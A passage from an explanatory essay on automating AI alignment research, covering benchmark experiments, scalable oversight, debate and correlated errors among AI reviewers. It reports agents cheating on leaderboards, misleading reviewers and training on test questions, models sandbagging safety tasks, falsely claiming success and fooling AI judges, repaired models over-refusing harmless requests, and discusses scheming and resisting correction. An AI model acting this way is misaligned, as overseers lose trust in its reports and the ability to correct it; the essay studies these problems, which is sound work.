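If a model gives honest answers in 60 percent of cases and training raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed 75 percent of the headroom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 90 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not get a high score by doing well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

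Agents needed to work with several benchmarks, because gains on a single one carried over poorly to others. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the headroom there. The same method closed 2 percent on a second prompt injection benchmark and minus 12 percent on a third, meaning the model got worse. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and the average gain on benchmarks they had not used was close to zero.

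With the full sets, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the headroom, according to Anthropic. The top method for every failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the model's worst behaviour. The selected methods helped on almost every failure in Petri, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are far better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

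In the audits, the winning methods did little or no better than methods from the middle of the leaderboard. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. On deception, the winning method reduced the untrained model's score from 7.5 to 5.7, and a mid-leaderboard method reduced it to 5.4. On prompt injection, the winner reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.1, and a mid-leaderboard method reduced it to 2.5. Much of the later improvement on the leaderboard may not have made the models noticeably safer, although the researchers audited only four methods for each failure.

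The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow precise instructions. Even so, the model's scores on following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a later version of the paper with "Reliably" removed from the title, explains that the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but could easily miss a smaller but real loss.

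### Did the agents beat human researchers?

For the August comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The people wrote down a method but never got to try it out, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored it. An agent whose first attempt failed could find out why and try again, about thirty times on average. A human researcher would normally do the same, but more slowly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This might reflect the difficulty of getting a training recipe right on paper as much as the quality of the ideas.

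On deception, Anthropic reports that six human proposals closed 20 percent of the headroom on average, while the agents closed 85 percent. But it also says that the agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so one person came much closer than the average suggests. That person's proposal and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, and differed mainly in their refinements. The person might have found some of those refinements if they had been able to test the idea a few times.

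The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy results from a team of five. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50, and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest measured score would be about 61 on average, even though the method that got it was no better than the rest. The human entries had far fewer chances to be lucky. Picking the highest of many noisy scores could easily produce a narrow win, but it can't explain the improvements on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the leaderboard's top method.

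Chen and colleagues accept both problems and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. They also note that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than their 28 participants.

The agents succeeded more by searching than by being original. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. When the researchers made two groups of agents propose only ideas that another model judged surprising, the benchmark scores stayed about the same or improved. In the Petri audits, however, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

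Human ideas did not improve the search either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Human directions had helped a lot in the April experiment, but they were used differently there. They were vague and served to keep nine agents from all doing the same thing, whereas in August each run began from one detailed proposal and the agents already had a survey of the literature. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

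People seem to matter more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new benchmarks and found that humans were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. In the August experiment, people had decided what to measure beforehand. For every benchmark they considered, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour in question.

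### Cheating in the August experiment

After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that noise would raise its score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

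The 2.4 percent rate is low, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The agents were also not trying very hard to avoid detection. Because agents make so many attempts, the rate comes to about four cases for each alignment failure, so anyone who picks the highest-scoring attempt has to make sure it is not one of those cases.

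Another easy way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, which breaks no rules. In two further runs, twelve agents at a time spent a week improving models with 32 and 72 billion parameters on ten kinds of harm at once. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because a separate check showed that the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 21.6.

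### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a powerful model improved a much weaker one. In the cycle that Bowkis and colleagues describe, a trusted system instead has to help align its more capable successor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* includes one early attempt at this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had been through some initial training with alignment data but had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet.

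The agent could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and reached 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

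Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to produce a model that behaves well in every situation its users create. The agent only had to do well on ten failures in an audit it could run repeatedly. The 65 percent is again the best of more than 50 attempts. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable. The result shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when it has a score to aim at, but leaves open whether the weaker model could tell that the stronger one was safe.

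### Results from outside Anthropic

No outside group appears to have repeated either experiment in full, although Anthropic has released the code for both. The closest attempt is a small one. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, took a version of Google's Gemma 4 model from which somebody had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to repair it. The agent had twelve hours and one graphics processor. Another OpenAI model graded the results, using questions that the agent had not seen during its work:

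| | Damaged model | Repaired model | Google's official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined safety score | 45.5 | 93.3 | 79.5 |
| Harmful help | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 | 26 of 663 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 | 8 of 348 |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than the official one, but it also refused 7 percent of harmless requests. Skye and Eam had set a limit of five percentage points above the damaged model's refusal rate. The repaired model met that limit on the questions used for development but exceeded it on new ones. The experiment was a single run with a single model, but it shows that the approach works with another company's agent and that excessive refusal is a problem there too.

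Google DeepMind has automated a different part of the work, testing models for misbehaviour. *Gram* (2026) describes a system that searches for sabotage by Gemini models in 17 simulated work situations, and it found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of trials. Such a system could supply scores for other agents to improve. Researchers at Arcadia Impact had trouble evaluating the results of their own automated alignment projects. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, they use three of these projects to argue that people need better tools for inspecting what the agents did and deciding whether the output is useful.

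Agents did less well on a broader task. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The best agent scored 23.2 percent, against 51.1 percent for the developers' official versions of the models. But agents could beat an official version on a narrow target, as when one trained a small Gemma model to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools. These results date from March and involve older agents, but they fit the pattern at Anthropic, where the largest gains came on specific, well-defined targets. Some agents cheated here as well, for instance by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

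### Benchmarks for safety research itself

These experiments all measured the models that agents produced, but a few newer benchmarks measure how good the agents are as safety researchers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In each of 20 tasks, an agent had to find the best feature for a concept, such as text in Portuguese, among 131,072 candidates. It wrote sample texts, observed which features responded, and submitted one feature.

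The benchmark then compared the agent's choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for the reference. Agents were nearly as good at finding features that respond to the concept and not to similar texts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. But a feature that responds to Portuguese doesn't necessarily make the model write in Portuguese, and agents were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. When the researchers artificially strengthened the chosen feature, the best agent's choices scored 31.5 and the reference features 57.8.

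These agents could not see their score while they worked. They had to design their own tests and interpret the results before committing to an answer, and Tan and colleagues found that they frequently misread their measurements. Anthropic's agents could submit an attempt, see the score and correct course, which may be part of why they did so well. Success on a scored problem may therefore not carry over to research in which the agent has to judge its own evidence. *Aligning Autoresearch* found a related weakness. On its benchmark HackBench, current agents were not good enough at locating cheating in research work.

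frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that developers have prominent benchmarks for automated capability research but no large, general one for safety research. A good one would tell researchers which tasks they can delegate and to which model, and companies might compete to top it. It could also help to expose sandbagging. OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks, and a model that did much worse on those than on similar capability tasks would arouse suspicion. But a benchmark would be less help against a model that held back on both. And since companies would train their agents to score well on it, the benchmark would be open to the same tricks that agents have used on other scores.

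### Cheap and fast, once the score exists

For scored problems, money is not much of an obstacle. An agent in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour in model access, against $150 an hour for a human participant. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, which is less than the $1,200 for one person to spend eight hours on a proposal. The agent figures exclude processor costs, which mattered little for the small models. In the week-long runs on larger models, twelve agents each had eight processors, for a total of about 16,000 processor-hours per run. The figures also exclude pay for the people who choose the benchmarks and check the results.

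Speed may matter more than the savings. If a round of research takes two months, a company with a three-month lead has time for only one. The April experiment took five days, so a company could run eighteen searches of that length in ninety days, or thirty-six if each took 60 hours, like the attempt on Claude Opus 4.8. A company could therefore do a good deal of this work even with a rival close behind, and Skye and Eam's experiment suggests that a very small group can do some of it too. But each search produces only a candidate method, and the company still has to train the full model and find out whether the method worked.

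The searches may also slow down as the problems get harder. The August agents could try so many ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training and could be scored quickly on the benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If one test took three days, an agent running them one after another could complete thirty in three months, about a fifth of what five agents did in 48 hours. The paper also warns that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

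## Research without a score and the errors nobody catches

The agents in Anthropic's experiments always had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* contrasts that work with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where people have to rely on their own judgement. Safety assessments also depend on judgement. If agents are to do most alignment research, they will have to do this kind of work too, and people will have to notice when they get it wrong.

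### Sorting the work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved, such as a model's score on an honesty benchmark after training. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. In one of his examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the model kept cheating but hid its intentions. No single score captures that finding, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and test rival explanations.

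Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor mathematics can settle before people need the answer, so people have to reach a view by thinking and arguing. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples. In alignment, conceptual work includes describing a danger that no existing model poses, proposing a training method that nobody can test yet, and deciding what to conclude from the evidence about a new model. Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can check it, regardless of how inventive it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations.

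He is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because scientists have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside a model, alter it and rerun an experiment at computer speed. He worries most about conceptual work, because philosophers have a much weaker record of settling their disputes.

The boundary between conceptual and empirical work is blurry. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that he underrates how much conceptual work ordinary science involves. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. More data won't help until someone works out whether those numbers all describe the same thing.

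In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) sorts the work by purpose instead. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the goal is set. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt describes empirical research as science and direct work as engineering.

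Here is roughly how the two schemes would classify some typical tasks:

| Task | Carlsmith | Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding training methods that raise an honesty score | Number-go-up | Empirical |
| Checking a new model's training data for examples that reward lying | Depends on how people check the result | Direct |
| Testing whether a model hides its intentions after training | Normal science | Empirical |
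| Designing the honesty benchmark | Normal science, if experiments can show whether it works | Conceptual |
| Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a model is safe | Conceptual | Conceptual |

The disagreement about benchmarks matters most. Cotton-Barratt accepts that researchers usually design benchmarks and run experiments together, but points out that design is often the hardest part and that nothing verifies progress on it. Agents might therefore learn to run every experiment long before they can decide what to measure. This would fit the August experiment, in which people chose and checked the benchmarks.

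Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt also have different priorities. Carlsmith wants enormous amounts of automated empirical research, partly because it could make conceptual research easier to check. Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical research, since companies will develop nearly the same skills for capability research anyway. People could instead prepare for it by specifying better metrics for the agents to optimize.

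### How honest research could produce a false verdict

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage their work. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then at least know that they had failed. They are concerned instead with assessments that look convincing but are wrong. Their argument goes roughly like this:

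1. The programme has to produce a safety assessment that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies.
3. The pieces of evidence are correlated, sometimes in ways that nobody knows about.
4. People make systematic mistakes in judging proxies and combining evidence, so some errors will get through whoever does the research.
5. Errors in AI research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research.
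6. By the time anyone discovers a wrong verdict, it may be too late to correct it.

Agents would therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and developers could not train them to do so simply by rewarding work that people approve of.

Bowkis and colleagues call an assessment accurate if it is calibrated. For example, if a company assessed many models and gave each a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should be scheming.

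In capability research, someone who wants a model to write better code can test the code by running it. Nobody can safely test alignment by giving a model a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers use proxies: honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how well those results predict what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause harm.

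Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear test of success and that people make systematic errors when judging it. Lacking a clear test does not by itself make a task hard to supervise. Nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell. Choosing which research to pursue is also hard to supervise, and scientists have made many mistakes about it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

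These problems affect human researchers too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse:

- Developers train agents on human approval, which rewards work that looks right. The errors that survive will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
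- Copies of an agent share the same network and training, so they may repeat one mistake across many papers.
- Agents produce much more research than people do. That leaves more room for hidden connections between results and puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.
- A case for the safety of a superintelligence may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

The problem could get worse once agents also invent the metrics. If agents had proposed the metric for the April experiment and it had been subtly flawed, every later result that relied on it would have had the same flaw.

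Bowkis and colleagues argue that models already misreport their work, citing developers' evaluations of two models from the first half of 2026. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible task in 29 percent of samples. These results support the claim that agents sometimes present failure as success. But the models had no honest way to succeed, so the rates reveal little about how they behave in ordinary work. Researchers also caught the cheating, so the rates can't show how often errors go unnoticed.

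The claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones rests mostly on reasoning, and some of the five reasons for it could weaken. For example, a company could make its agents write less, or use agents from several developers. The claim that mistakes may be permanent depends on how powerful the model is. Companies regularly find and fix faults in released models. But if a wrong safety assessment led a company to deploy a model that could resist correction, the company might not be able to fix it.

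### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much sharing a theory could matter.

Suppose that scheming and not scheming are equally likely before anyone does any research. Agents then run ten studies, and the model passes them all. A safe model would always pass such a study, while a scheming model would pass half the time, so each pass is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten:

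P(scheming | ten passes) = (1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 10 percent chance that this is false, in which case even a scheming model would pass every time:

P(ten passes | scheming) = 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

The chance of scheming is now more than ninety times as high, although every study was sound on its own terms. Ten more studies of the same sort would reduce it only from 9.2 to 9.1 percent. One extra study that did not need the assumption, and was no stronger than the others, would reduce it to 4.8 percent. Showing that the assumption had only a 1 percent chance of being false would reduce it to about 1.1 percent. A company that can easily produce hundreds of similar studies should therefore spend some of that effort on identifying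 the assumptions they share.

The calculation is easy because the assumption and the probability are known, but in practice somebody has to notice the assumption first. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers do, and that a new model ability can undermine many papers at once. For example, if a model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would fail together. A company could base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an agent.

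AI judges already show a similar effect on a much simpler task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

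With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 percent. (It is a coincidence that 9.1 percent is so close to the figure in the invented example.)

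Kohli also estimated that panels of people were roughly twice as independent as the AI panel, which gives some support to the claim that AI research will be more correlated. But the right answers came from the same pool of people, which probably favors the human panels, and judging pairs of sentences is very different from judging research.

Using models from different developers seems the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

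P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when their verdicts were read from their internal activity in one way. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read in another way. The formula helps to explain this. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, the same fall in correlation would reduce shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2 percent. A more accurate checker may therefore reduce shared errors more than one that differs more from the model it checks.

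*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models. Better agents would make fewer errors, but another agent might be less likely to catch the ones that remained.

### Clients who cannot judge the expert

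John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a broader objection. He begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody could draw them, and the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the client's position.

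Because of their ignorance, clients cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and they may misunderstand even an honest expert. They also may not notice that anything has gone wrong, so they never start to fix it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model merely continues the text as similar text on the internet would continue. A colleague examines the network and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss trusts the answer. Nobody has realised that the answer has nothing to do with what would happen. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

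He proposes that people learn more about alignment themselves, especially about aligning systems much smarter than humans. Even partial understanding would help. Better software for reviewing an AI's work would help too, but its designers would need the same expertise to know which mistakes to guard against.

The usual reply, from Leike, is that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. A reviewer of Wentworth's post adds that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and human debate doesn't seem that hopeless. The reply is persuasive for a proof or an experiment that others can repeat, but weaker for hard-to-supervise tasks, where a wrong answer may be as easy to accept as a right one. The reviewer is also imagining a cautious project that moves one step at a time, considers the AI's proposals at length and has safeguards that nobody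 yet knows how to build. A company with a three-month lead would struggle to work that way.

Carlsmith also argues that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment by themselves must think they could recognise a solution. He admits that the comparison between human and AI research is imperfect, because people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research and may have less reason to believe it of an AI.

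### Training agents on questions people can grade

Joshua Clymer has the best answer to Wentworth, because he accepts that the graders may not know the right answers. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, he suggests that they grade how agents reach their conclusions, including whether an agent changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who keep a stone moving in the right direction without placing it on the target.

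Graders might reward agents for agreeing with them, so Clymer would choose questions on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers could train several agents in slightly different ways and have them debate important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

Developers could also test whether the training had worked, for instance by training agents without any data from after 2020 and seeing whether they could predict later events or rediscover major results. An agent that did this well would have shown that it could reach conclusions its graders had not given it. An experiment could therefore show Clymer's answer to be wrong, which is its main advantage over the general claim that judging is easier than producing.

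The method works only if what an agent learns on questions people can grade carries over to questions they can't. Clymer says it would fail if agents were already seriously misaligned, or became so as their research grew more complex. An agent that wanted approval might appear to seek the truth while people could check its work, then tell them what they wanted to hear once they couldn't. Critics who commented on Clymer's post doubted that current training methods would produce the required honesty. One pointed out that the worrying kind of bad research is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work. Another said that agents with no interesting ideas might still make some safety work five to ten times as fast by doing week-long technical tasks, but that people could not safely defer to their conclusions.

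Bowkis and colleagues agree that generalisation is one of the two leading options, but see a problem with confirming that it has worked. Suppose a company wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The company can't reliably grade such designs, so it trains the agent on a task that seems closely related, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't really measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the agent can also design a good experiment, the company would have to judge its designs, which it still can't do reliably.

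They are also not persuaded by the argument that models already write well even though good writing has no exact definition. People can recognise good writing, so developers can train models directly on human feedback about it. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do on tasks where the feedback is wrong.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. In the August experiment, methods carried over to new benchmarks much better if agents had developed them on several. Gorbett and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of undetected errors, training a detector to pick out claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. On familiar kinds of claim, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On datasets it had not seen, the figure fell to about 65 percent, which is still better than guessing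 but too low to rely on the detector alone.

### Using agents to improve the checking

Carlsmith's main reply is that automated empirical research could make the other kinds of research easier to check. He distinguishes between checking the work itself and checking how it was produced. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can read it, or can look into its authors' reputations and how the publisher reviewed it. Most people combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing so much detail, but the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

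Agents could run large numbers of experiments to improve how researchers judge both the work itself and the agents that did it. A company could test ways of judging the work by keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people notice them. They could learn how far to trust the agents by training a model on easy physics problems, testing it on harder ones they could still check, and using the pattern to estimate how well it would do on problems they could not check. Studies of the model's internal activity might show whether it was trying to help.

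Carlsmith thinks this research is a promising place to start because it can begin before the hardest conceptual questions are answered. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mainly by doing more of the empirical work they already do. The April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision was an early step in this direction, but it did not test whether people could then judge conceptual research any better.

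Bowkis and colleagues want many of the same experiments. They suggest giving non-experts tasks that only experts can mark, and asking agents to continue completed research projects whose results are missing from their training data. They also propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This could provide some of the missing evidence about how many errors people fail to catch.

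The disagreement is about how much such experiments could establish. Each one needs questions with known answers, and someone must then judge whether the results apply to questions whose answers are unknown. Carlsmith himself says a safety assessment for an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, because people would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go unnoticed at this step. Better checking methods could make the errors smaller and rarer, but people would still have to decide when the methods were good enough.

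### Splitting hard judgements into easier ones

Researchers have also spent years on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate another AI's work. Once that other AI is good enough, it helps them evaluate harder work. One assistant might check a paper's code and another its statistics, leaving a person to decide what the results mean. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. A judge who could not evaluate a whole argument might still be able to evaluate the one step the debaters end up disputing.

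Google DeepMind has tested debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that did not see the correct answers. When the solver worked alone, it learned to fool the judge, mainly by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution.

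Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic did not collapse as training continued. On a real hard-to-supervise task, nobody would have the correct answers needed to know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. These limits make subtle mistakes harder to explain, and alignment research probably contains more of them than school-style maths does. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested the method on tasks without clear answers.

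Debate has had some success with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is only slightly better than chance. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. When the second question was about a related topic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but that change was not statistically significant.

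A weighted vote among several people did better, reaching 65.3 percent. AI judges gave mixed results. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent. That fall could be due to chance. The reliability of AI judges matters for automated alignment research because people could not judge every debate if agents produced research very quickly.

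*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the AIs should work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that the judge can verify, instead of trying to win. This might remove some of the incentive to mislead, but it works only if the dispute can be reduced to points the judge can check.

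Carlsmith thinks these methods probably have limits. A large team of ordinary online workers probably could not evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate the research. He is more optimistic about an alignment MVP, because people would only have to evaluate research at the level of top human experts.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some of the smaller questions will still be hard to supervise. For example, an assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new and more capable one, and experts could easily disagree about that. Splitting the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

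The other difficulty is combining the smaller judgements. Debate usually divides a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so one false step refutes it. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could correctly decide that each study favoured safety by two to one, then multiply the results as if the studies were independent and arrive at a 0.1 percent chance of scheming instead of 9 percent.

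Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies alone, and its success would provide a score. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle. But if all the original research relied on the same false assumption, the agent could predict its conclusions perfectly from the new studies even though those studies were wrong.

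## The time between useful AI and dangerous AI

Automated alignment research would fail if dangerous AI arrived too soon, even if people could check everything that AI agents produced. The research needs a period when AI is good enough to help with alignment but not yet able, or at least not inclined, to cause a catastrophe. The value of that period depends on how long it lasts and how much AI speeds up research during it.

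In his essay "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith calls this period a "sweet spot". It begins when AI could radically improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem, provided they can get it to do the work. It ends when AI becomes able to disempower humanity despite people's precautions. Better computer security and monitoring could therefore lengthen the period, and AI could help with both. A company could keep automating alignment research after the period ended, but it would be relying on the AI to choose not to take over.

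Some people expect no period between useful AI and dangerous AI, because they think any AI that could help substantially with alignment research could also take over. Others expect one too short to make a difference. Carlsmith thinks either could be right.

The period seems to have begun for some kinds of research. The agents in Anthropic's April and August experiments found training methods that worked, at least on small models. AI is further behind on research that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If agents learn to run experiments long before they learn to interpret the results, there may be little time left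 in which they can do both safely.

### Would an AI that can do serious science scheme?

Carlsmith discusses the view, which he calls "if science then scheming", that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. If so, AI would have dangerous motives by the time it was good enough to serve as an alignment MVP.

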